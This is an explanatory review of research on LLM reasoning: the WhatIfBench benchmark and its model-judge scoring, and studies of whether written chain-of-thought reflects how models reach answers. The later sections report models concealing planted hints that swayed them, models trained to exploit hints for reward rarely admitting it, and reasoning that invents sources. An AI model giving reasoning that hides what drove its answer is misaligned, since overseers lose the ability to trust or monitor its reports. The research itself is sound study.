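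This doesn't necessarily make voting less useful overall. The share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time also fell with reasoning, from 36.9% to 13.6%, and Althoubi finds that the two effects roughly cancel. Voting can still do harm on the problems that models continue to get wrong more often than right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it hurt small models on most hard science problems.

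### When longer reasoning makes things worse

He compared answers with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. Other researchers have varied the amount of reasoning while giving the model a misleading cue.

One experiment in *EconCausal* resembles these policy questions. The prompt gives a related study's finding with the wrong sign. For example, it might say that larger subsidies led fewer people in a Chinese province to take up insurance, then ask how subsidies affected take-up in an American programme. GPT models became more accurate when reasoning effort went from minimal to low. But when Lee and colleagues raised it from low to high, or switched on Claude Haiku's reasoning, accuracy fell by an average of 9.7 points, and agreement with the false sign rose by the same amount. Extra reasoning made little difference when the related finding was reported correctly. Each test used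 only 100 questions, but the results suggest that a model can use extra reasoning steps to build on a false precedent.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) found that familiar wording can have a similar effect. One of its questions describes a room of people in which there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 tried to apply the solution to the famous birthday problem, and became less accurate with more reasoning. Adding irrelevant details tended to raise accuracy, apparently because they made the famous problem harder to recognize.

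In another test, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, and Claude Opus 4 relied on them when it answered without reasoning. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Its first intuition was right, so the harm from longer reasoning doesn't always come from clinging to a prior belief. Showing the model examples of other students and their grades largely fixed the problem. Several of the nine models showed no clear decline on this test, and accuracy on standard arithmetic stayed high however long the models reasoned.

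Reasoning can also make a model more confident in a guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* gives an example in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to recall when a researcher received an honour. The model gave no answer at low effort, but at high effort it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, and invented details to support it. On one set of factual questions, 95% of the model's new errors at higher effort were on questions it had previously declined to answer, so they came mostly from answering more often, not from changing right answers to wrong ones. The paper also argues that if a fact can't be inferred from the question, more computation by the same model can't supply information the model lacks. This applies to the daycare fines too.

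The length of a model's reasoning doesn't reliably indicate its effect, because the model's first belief can influence both. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Mistral-7B wrote shorter reasoning when it was already confident, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models, including Claude Opus 4.7 on eight of nine estimation questions. But the models reasoned longer after certain first estimates, and those estimates may also explain the lower bias.

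Even experiments that try to control the amount of reasoning may change it less than intended. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 regardless of the limit. A short instruction may help more. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number, on all five test questions, although five are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057).

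## Open-ended what-if questions without a single right answer

A model's answer about the daycare fines can be checked against Gneezy and Rustichini's counts of late parents. No such data exist for a world where smartphones never caught on, so a question about that world can have more than one right answer. One might describe a slower spread of the mobile internet, and another might describe the devices people would have carried instead.

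Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 open-ended what-if questions. They gathered 611 candidates from sites such as Quora, Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and AlternateHistory, and rejected 64%. Of the remaining questions, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 are about both.

The answer to an open-ended what-if question is itself an explanation, whereas the answer to a sum in base nine makes sense without the working. Open-ended questions therefore have no natural direct answer to use as a baseline. A short reply such as "Taxi firms would have done better" would get few marks from any grader. Wang and colleagues could still have compared replies with reasoning on and off, but they didn't, so their results don't show how much reasoning helps.

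### How an essay becomes a number

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two ways. The process score measures how clearly the text connects causes to effects, and takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into short claims.
2. Link the claims that the answer relates to each other, and label each link. Only four labels count as causal: cause, condition, result and consequence. Links such as contrast or background don't affect the score.
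3. For each causal link, reread the whole answer and decide, yes or no, whether the text expresses that link in that direction. The default is no.
4. Divide the number of accepted causal links by the total. An answer with no causal links scores zero.

Wang and colleagues give a full example about what would have happened if American women had flown as combat pilots in the Second World War. According to the reply, women's deaths in combat would have made Americans confront the question of women's citizenship decades earlier. This contains two claims and an explicit causal link between them. If the reply had mentioned the deaths and the debate in separate paragraphs without stating the link, the judge should have rejected the link, even if every reader would have inferred it.

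The rubric score measures how well an answer covers what it should. Each question has its own criteria, and GPT-5.4 gives the answer 1 to 10 points on each. The answer about the pilots got 3 for what earlier change would have let women fly in combat, 5 for how the armed forces would have integrated them, 6 for how they would have affected the war, 6 for what would have followed at home, and 5 for being consistent and suitably cautious. That is 25 out of 50, or a rubric score of 50. It got only 3 on the first criterion because it doesn't explain how the change came about. The question doesn't ask for this, and a reader could fairly take the women pilots as given.

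The final score is the average of the two. If the judge accepted 13 of 20 causal links in that reply, its process score would be 65 and its final score 57.5. If the reply then gained five more links, all too vague for the judge to accept, its process score would fall to 52 (13/25) and its final score to 51, even though nothing else in it had changed.

A single sentence with one clear causal link could therefore score 100 for process. Even if it got the lowest mark on every criterion, for a rubric score of 10, its final score would be 55. When Wang and colleagues merely restated the question, however, they got an average of 6.04, nearly all of it from the 10 rubric points that any answer gets.

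### Scores and failures of six models

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

GPT-5.5's score of 64.62 is not the percentage of questions it answered correctly, and the scale is hard to interpret in other ways. One clear sentence could earn 55, but two of the six models averaged less than that. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 40.80, only 11 points behind GLM-5.1.

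The six models' ranking on WhatIfBench closely matches their ranking on a general index of model ability (a correlation of 0.94), while their ranking on CounterBench matches it much less closely (0.37). Six models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but WhatIfBench may largely measure general ability.

All six models had higher process scores on science questions than on questions about history and society. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stable mechanisms of science. Another possible reason is that writers on history tend to leave more causal links for the reader to infer.

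Wang and colleagues also labelled the faults in weak answers, those with a final score below 60. The table shows the percentage of each model's weak answers that had each fault. An answer can have several.

| Model | Causal gap | Premise drift | Missing mechanism | Broken chain | Rubric requirements missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.3 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 42.0 | 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.6 | 30.3 | 34.9 | 41.3 | 27.5 |
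| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.9 | 38.8 | 47.8 | 47.0 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.3 | 35.5 | 29.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.9 | 38.8 | 57.2 | 55.3 | 44.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.5 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 46.8 |

The most common fault for every model was a causal gap, meaning an unsupported link or a missing step between two claims. This is partly a result of the method, because rejected links lower the process score, which contributes to an answer being rated weak.

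Premise drift here means any departure from the supposed condition, such as describing a world without smartphones in which people still hail cars with an app. The rates are shares of each model's weak answers, and the stronger models had fewer of those, so the rates understate the differences between models. The percentages fit whole numbers of answers if GPT-5.5 had 69 weak answers and GLM-5.1 had 158. If so, premise drift affected at least 10 of GPT-5.5's 220 answers (5%) and at least 61 of GLM-5.1's (28%). The true numbers may be higher because nobody labelled the answers that scored 60 or more.

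Few of the wrong answers to questions about the rewritten Wikipedia articles matched the real-world facts, but those articles stated the invented details explicitly. A model asked to imagine a world without smartphones gets one sentence about that world and must fill in the rest from what it knows about the real one, so it has many more chances to include something that is true only in the real world.

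### CausalCoT and CoIn

Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the two structured prompts that Chen and colleagues compared on CounterBench: CausalCoT, which starts by extracting a causal graph, and CoIn, which adds a final check of each inferred value.

| Score | Questions | Default prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Science | 72.77 | 63.98 | 69.16 |
| Process | History and society | 57.38 | 68.32 | 69.60 |
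| Process | Mixed | 65.32 | 68.78 | 73.65 |
| Process | All | 65.94 | 66.12 | 69.61 |
| Rubric | Science | 64.00 | 68.34 | 62.63 |
| Rubric | History and society | 61.98 | 67.88 | 61.15 |
| Rubric | Mixed | 64.80 | 70.00 | 64.84 |
| Rubric | All | 63.31 | 68.37 | 62.33 |
| Final | All | 64.62 | 67.25 | 65.97 |

CausalCoT raised the final score by 2.63 points, the rubric score by 5.06 and the process score by only 0.18. CoIn raised the final score by 1.35 points and the process score by 3.67, but lowered the rubric score by 0.98.

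CausalCoT barely changed the process score overall, but the score fell by almost 9 points on science questions and rose by 11 on history and society. CoIn lowered the score by 4 points on science questions and raised it by 12 on history and society.

A structured prompt might improve an answer's coverage. A model that lists what affects what before it writes is more likely to mention pilot training or the backlash after the war, and so more likely to satisfy the rubric. CausalCoT raised the rubric score by 4 to 6 points in all three categories, which fits this explanation. CoIn didn't, perhaps because its instructions are about computing values carefully rather than finding more causes.

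The prompt might also just make causal links more explicit. If a reply lists these links, the judge can accept ones that an ordinary essay leaves unstated. Essays about history probably leave more of them unstated, so listing them could raise scores more. The 11-point rise could then come from a change in presentation rather than better reasoning.

Neither explanation accounts for the fall on science questions. CausalCoT may have led GPT-5.5 to name more links than it explained, which would lower the share the judge accepts. The number of links per answer would help test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report it for the two prompts. They also don't say whether the judge saw the preparatory steps or only the essay that followed. Rewriting all the answers as plain prose before grading them would help separate better content from clearer labelling.

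Formatting could also affect the grades. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and the like. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, choosing it 73–97% of the time on a sample of the pairs, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The default WhatIfBench prompt discourages bullet points, so replies to a six-step prompt may well look more structured. But Soumik's judges were older models that compared two answers side by side, and GPT-5.4 may not show the same preference when it grades one answer at a time.

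CoIn's overall gain may also be noise. Asking GPT-5.5 for a shorter answer, with no advice on how to reason, raised its final score by 0.96 points, nearly as much as CoIn did. The large shifts in the process score are less likely to be noise, since asking for longer or shorter answers changed that score by less than 1 point on both science and history.

CoIn did better than CausalCoT on CounterBench, where the question states all the causal relations and the model only has to apply them. CausalCoT did better overall on these open-ended questions, possibly because the model has to think of the relations itself. GPT-5.5 was the only model tested with the two prompts, and it already had the highest score and the least premise drift. A weaker model might gain more because it has more room to improve, or less because it can't follow the instructions.

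### What the judge checks

The process score measures whether the answer's text supports a causal link, not whether the link is true. "The fine made it expensive to be late, so fewer parents came late" would pass, although more parents actually came late. Wang and colleagues write that the score also reflects whether a mechanism is plausible, but their printed instructions limit the judge to what the answer expresses. The rubric score does penalise factual errors that GPT-5.4 recognises.

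Wang and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ones. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Score | Between humans | Between GPT-5.4 and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.918 | 0.812 |
| Rubric | 0.921 | 0.875 |
| Final | 0.937 | 0.833 |

GPT-5.4's final scores differed from the humans' by an average of 5.9 points, while the humans' scores differed from each other by 3.7. Averaging over 220 answers removes much of the random error, but not a consistent preference for a particular style. GPT-5.4's ranking of the answers agreed least with the humans' on the rubric score, with a rank correlation of 0.726, compared with 0.888 between humans. Almost all of CausalCoT's gain came from the rubric score.

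Three human audits of the graphs found that 93–95% of the causal relations were valid. This is hard to reconcile with the process scores, which imply that the judge rejected 34–46% of the causal links in an average answer. The auditors may have accepted links that a sensible reader would infer, while the judge required them to be stated explicitly. If so, many "causal gaps" are links the answer left unstated rather than mistakes in its reasoning.

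Wang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the six models' answers. It ranked the models in the same order as GPT-5.4 had, and its final scores differed from GPT-5.4's by 0.63 points on average and 1.57 at most. It scored GPT-5.5 slightly higher than GPT-5.4 had, and Claude Opus 4.7 slightly lower, so GPT-5.5's lead doesn't seem to come from an OpenAI judge favouring an OpenAI model.

The agreement between the two judges is limited evidence that the scores are right, because models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared model judges with human raters on seven sets of texts, such as essays and dialogues, graded on a scale. On all seven, the models agreed with one another more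 than with the human ratings. In the cases where Jev, a cheap judge that gives no explanations, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent.

A clearer rubric doesn't necessarily make model judges agree more with human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric for news summaries on which five model judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. The comparison with humans is therefore better evidence for the WhatIfBench scores than the second judge is.

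### Longer answers

Longer answers didn't score noticeably better on WhatIfBench. GPT-5.5 got 64.62 with the default prompt, 65.21 when asked for a long answer and 65.58 when asked for a short one. The judge, GPT-5.4, had instructions not to reward length or fluency, which may have helped prevent a bias toward longer answers. In Soumik's experiment with other judges, Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models tended to prefer an answer padded to almost three times its length, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version.

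Length can also sway people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each was to be correct. Readers were more confident when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. This misplaced confidence was measurable because the questions had known answers, but someone reading an answer to an open-ended question may never discover that their confidence was misplaced.

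A detailed account can be less likely to be true than a brief one. Suppose an answer reaches its conclusion in five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right if the previous one is. The chance that all five are right is only 33% (0.8⁵), compared with 64% for an answer with two such steps. The five-step answer will usually seem better explained, and if it states every link clearly, its process score will be 100. A careful writer would say how uncertain the later steps are, but only one of the five criteria in the pilots example gives marks for that.

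## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A reader can judge whether the steps in an answer about a world without smartphones make sense, but can't tell from the text alone whether the model used them to reach its conclusion. The model may have reached the conclusion first and then written steps to support it, in which case the reasoning is unfaithful even if it sounds sensible.

How likely the written steps are to produce the answer should depend on the question. If Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy, and a capable model can say so without writing any steps. Any steps it writes may have no effect on the answer. In the office lunch problem, the model has to infer an unstated fee from one bill and then price eleven trays. Few models would get to $648.78 without writing something down, so the steps probably help produce the answer. The daycare question falls in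 between. A model could answer it from partial recall of a study or a general assumption about fines, then write a paragraph of economics unrelated to either.

Researchers test faithfulness by intervening, and nearly all of their experiments used ordinary exam questions. What these imply about hypothetical questions is an inference.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model correctly says that lateness would have decreased if the daycare centres had not introduced the fine. We ask again, adding that a Stanford professor who studies incentives believes the answer is "increase". The model now answers "increase" and explains that parents are late more often when lateness costs them nothing. The explanation never mentions the professor, whose opinion is the only difference between the two prompts, so it seems to omit what changed the answer.

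Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models followed cues their reasoning didn't mention. Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), summarised in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU (school to professional subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

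The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space. Training that rewarded correct answers modestly increased how often models mentioned the hints, then stopped helping. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened in 10,276 cases with a written hint, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for an answer key that the prompt described as stolen to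 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5%, the lowest rate, for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before.

These percentages depend a lot on how researchers word the hints and judge the replies. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, and his judge used a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgment. Young's two methods of judging also gave different rates for the same replies: 69.7% and 82.6% overall, and 68.3% and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

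A hint test can catch an omission only when the answer changes, so it loses information in all other cases, as Meek, Sprejer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025). A single changed answer doesn't prove that the hint influenced the model, because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes a check in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 198 science questions twice without a hint. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. A model that does mention the professor may still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.

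The test is also becoming less useful as models ignore planted hints more often. Claude Sonnet 3.7 already ignored many of METR's clues more than 85% of the time.

Unfaithful reasoning can occur even when the prompt contains no hint. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), a model was asked to compare the release dates of two films, with the question asked in both directions. It answered yes to one version 25 times out of 25 and to the reverse 23 times out of 25, and seems to have invented different dates for the same film to fit its answers. We could test the daycare question the same way, by asking whether lateness would have been higher without the fine and, separately, whether it would have been lower. If the model confidently answered yes to both and gave a different theory of how parents behave each time, that would show it had made up at least one of the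 theories to fit its answer.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Other tests keep the question the same but alter the reasoning. In the earlier puzzle, Wrox occurs even though neither Nuv nor Splee does. A correct solution finds that Druk is 0, so Plog is 1, and the effect passes through Skrim, Zimb and Yurd to Wrox.

We could cut the reasoning off at "Druk is 0" and demand an answer. If the model gets this and similar puzzles right just as often as before, it didn't need to write the later steps. (One puzzle wouldn't be enough, since a guess is right half the time.) Or we could change "Plog is 1" to "Plog is 0" and let the model carry on from there. It might do one of three things:

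- *Carry the error forward.* Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox all become 0, and the model answers no.
- *Correct it openly.* The model writes that Plog happens when Druk doesn't, changes the value back to 1 and answers yes.
- *Pass over it.* The next line says that Skrim is 1, with no explanation, and the model answers yes.

When a researcher puts an error in one line of the written reasoning and the model carries it forward, the altered line determined what followed. If the model ignores the error, the answer came from somewhere else, perhaps the original question or computation inside the network.

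Lanham and colleagues (2023) shortened, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) treated the reasoning as a mediator between question and answer, and found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. In one example, the question was whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, and the altered reasoning was about Neptune, who is a sea god like Poseidon. It isn't obvious that GPT-4 was at fault, though, because a sensible reader would ignore irrelevant notes about Neptune when answering a question about Vulcan. Paul, West and colleagues then built FRODO, a method that trains small models to follow their reasoning more closely.

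In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) made Google's Gemma-2-9B continue from the corrupted step, as in the Wrox example. They used questions that the model had already answered correctly in at least three steps. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a single corrupted step led to a wrong answer, next to the model's ordinary accuracy on each set.

| Questions | Ordinary accuracy | Wrong after one corrupted step |
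|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on the reasoning already written. If this holds for hypothetical questions, a mistake in the written reasoning about Plog should change Gemma's answer, while a mistake about Paris should not.

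A question can be hard without needing written steps. Within MMLU, errors in the reasoning carried through to the answer most often (53.7%) on "global facts", a subject that mainly tests recall. A model that is uncertain about a fact may follow a false sentence in its reasoning, but this suggestibility doesn't show that the model's own sentences had produced its original answer.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to the difficulty of the task and only 0.8% to the kind of corruption. But their figures for multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard suggest that the kind of corruption can matter more than this. Altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, compared with at most about 24% for misleading sentences.

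Open and silent correction are also hard to tell apart. When Jia and Mu gave the automated judge four different sets of instructions, the share of recoveries it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. It was much easier to tell whether the error had carried through, and two human annotators agreed on this in all 500 cases they read.

Another problem arises when a model reads finished reasoning instead of continuing it. Suppose the text about our exam student says that 50 + 27 + 5 = 82 but ends with "The answer is 77." *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that small models given such contradictory text usually repeat the wrong answer in the last line. Larger models did so less often, with rates of 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

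The last steps of the reasoning can look more important than they are if one of them states the answer. Corrupting the final third of the reasoning lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points after Garcia deleted the sentence that stated the answer. Jia and Mu partly avoid this problem by having the model write the remaining steps itself, although one of their alterations asserts a wrong answer outright. Garcia's material includes a set of 150 common-sense questions, and counterfactual questions are one of its five types.

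Cutting the reasoning short can reveal steps that a model writes after it has already settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues, who call such reasoning "performative". But Garcia found that models had settled on the final answer early less than 5% of the time. Late steps can still be useful without changing the answer, as when a model checks a sum and finds it correct.

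### Inserting an argument for another answer

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests a larger disturbance than a single wrong number by inserting a whole argument for a different conclusion at the start of the model's reasoning.

In the question about Paris and Italy, the model on its own reasons that the tower is in Paris and Paris is now in Italy, so the answer is Italy. The experimenter then runs the question again, but introduces premise drift by writing the start of the reasoning: the tower is in Paris, and Paris is the capital of France, so the tower is in France. The model has to continue from there.

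Han and colleagues call the answer that a piece of text supports its *stance*. They compare the stances of the reasoning, any explanation that follows it and the final answer. The output has a *consistent stance* if each part supports the same answer as the part before or identifies the specific flaw that justifies a change. The reasoning has *causal influence* if inserting an argument into it changes the stance of the model's later reasoning or final answer. To count as faithful, the reasoning must have causal influence, and both the original and the new output must have a consistent stance. Han and colleagues score only the cases where the inserted argument conflicts with the model's own reasoning.

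Applied to the Eiffel Tower, these definitions give the following results.

| How the model continues | Consistent stance | Causal influence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers "France" | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Answers "Italy" without comment | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Objects that the question puts Paris in Italy, and answers "Italy" | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The model that gives the wrong answer passes, which is reasonable because the test measures whether the answer follows the reasoning. The last row is harder to accept, because a model fails if it identifies the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer. Han and colleagues treat open correction as faithful and print an example of it, but their formula counts it as faithful only if the final answer differs from the original.

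The benchmark has 7,186 problems covering programming, mathematics, logic, scientific tables, medical abstracts, law and the review of research papers. The problems are ordinary, and only the inserted reasoning is "counterfactual". OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments and later judged the stances. Across twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights, 49.7% of the scored cases were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful most often (73.3%) and Magistral-Small least often (26.1%).

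Scores were lowest in programming (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest in law (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that models have to repair a mathematical error before they can continue the solution, and often do so silently, whereas a legal argument can take several defensible routes. But more than half of the failures in programming and mathematics came from a lack of influence, and these may include cases where the model openly rejected a bad argument. The arguments in these two areas also seem to have been weaker. Human reviewers accepted 15 of the 20 mathematics arguments and 13 of the 20 programming arguments they checked, compared with all 20 in law.

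Han and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness. After adjusting for model and task, the correlation between the two was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31).

One of their examples shows how faithful reasoning can be wrong. The problem was to count the mathematical groups of a certain size in which adding four copies of any element gives zero. The inserted argument wrongly excluded a group in which two copies already give zero, since four copies then give zero as well. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output repeated the exclusion and answered two instead of three. In another example, gpt-oss-20b received a legal question and an argument for the wrong option. It switched to the right option without saying what was wrong with the argument, so a user couldn't learn from the text how the model had reached its answer.

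Han and colleagues also compared differently trained versions of the same model. The table shows the percentage of scored cases in which each version was faithful.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement | 58.7 | – |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding reinforcement training to supervised training lowered the score by 10 to 14 points. Han and colleagues think this is because the rewards depend only on format and correct final answers, not on whether the reasoning and the answer agree. That may be right, but reinforcement training alone barely changed MiMo's score. In 69% of the failures for the MiMo version with both kinds of training, the reasoning did not influence the answer. This would also happen if the model had learned to catch planted errors and return to its own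 answer, so part of the drop in score could reflect an improvement. Separately counting the cases where the model openly corrects an error would help show whether it does.

The method requires writing into a model's reasoning, which developers of closed commercial models generally don't allow. Han and colleagues instead put the flawed argument into an earlier turn of the conversation and asked the model to continue. On the mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%. GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticised it, which is sensible, but the test is meant to measure how a model handles flaws in its own reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore leave both models out of the main comparison.

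### Predicting the next answer

If an explanation describes how a model reaches its answers, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose we ask whether Saturday's match would have gone ahead if it had rained, and the model answers no, explaining that the club cancels whenever the pitch is wet. We would then expect it to answer no if asked whether the match would have gone ahead after someone left the sprinklers on all night. If it answers yes, its explanation was misleading about how it answers such questions.

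*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed testing whether a model's explanation helps others predict its answers to similar questions, which requires no access to the model's internals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer a question that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

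The measure is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that comes from the explanation. If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations produced between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

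Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five of the models making predictions. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men, so the principle didn't determine its answers.

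Dilemmas like this are hypothetical questions, so this evidence is direct. The other six sets of questions that Mayne and colleagues used were ordinary predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the misleading explanations may reflect random variation between answers. A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the written steps caused the answer, since an accurate description written afterwards would help just as much with the prediction.

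In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran each version 30 times to account for random variation. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short function for generating random numbers, with two inputs named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30 replies, so the familiar names had misled it, much as a familiar number base can.

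Karvonen and colleagues then asked models hypothetical questions about themselves, such as whether their description would change if the inputs had other names. Unlike most counterfactual questions, these have answers that anyone can check by making the change and running the model again. Training on these questions made models better at predicting their own behaviour, including in kinds of cases not covered in the training. The researchers switched reasoning off for the main experiments. When they tested reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

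A model's reasoning may do well on tests with planted hints and still be a poor guide to its other answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would help a second model predict their answers. The score for detecting the influence of planted hints rose by 35 points. On more general questions, such as the same question about a different substance, predictions improved by only 2 points. The two scores aren't on the same scale, but the contrast suggests that it is much easier to teach models to admit they used a hint than to explain a decision.

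### When the model needs its steps

Some researchers think the case against written reasoning is overstated. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes complete reasoning, which captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer, from necessary reasoning, which can't be changed without changing the answer. Hint tests mostly find incomplete reasoning. A pupil who doesn't mention that a friend told her the answer has left out something important, but if she had to decode the friend's message on paper, her written work will include the decoding.

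METR built its experiment on the idea that written reasoning is a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. The researchers collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers and, for each model, kept the ones it failed in all ten attempts. They then added a clue that gave the answer away, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

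The 131 clues ranged from stating the answer to hiding it behind a calculation. METR measured how much a model needed written steps by asking it to decode each clue without reasoning first. If the model almost never succeeded, the clue required written steps.

Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails what METR calls strict faithfulness because it gives a false source for the numbers. It passes a relaxed standard, under which the reasoning must either mention the clue or contain every major step, because it shows the whole calculation. Reasoning that only attributes 23 to divine inspiration fails both standards, since it neither mentions the clue nor shows the steps.

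METR ran the test on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written steps, it found three in which a model may have failed the relaxed standard. Even on the hard clues, the reasoning was not reliably faithful by the strict standard. An automated reader given the reasoning but not the clue still correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't.

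These results come from an artificial setting in which METR had to use an unusual prompt that pressed the models to follow the clues. That prompt may have made them mention the clues more. The automated reader may also have picked up on a difference in the problems, because the model could solve only the ones used in the runs without clues. METR expects written reasoning to be much less revealing about simple influences, such as a preference for agreeing with the user.

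That limit matters in practice because some papers treat written reasoning as an explanation of a model's decisions. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to this and counts 16 of 42 medical AI papers that do it. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether it would recommend the same treatment if the patient were a man. The patient's sex could affect the recommendation without the model having to calculate anything, so its reasoning might describe the symptoms and never mention sex.

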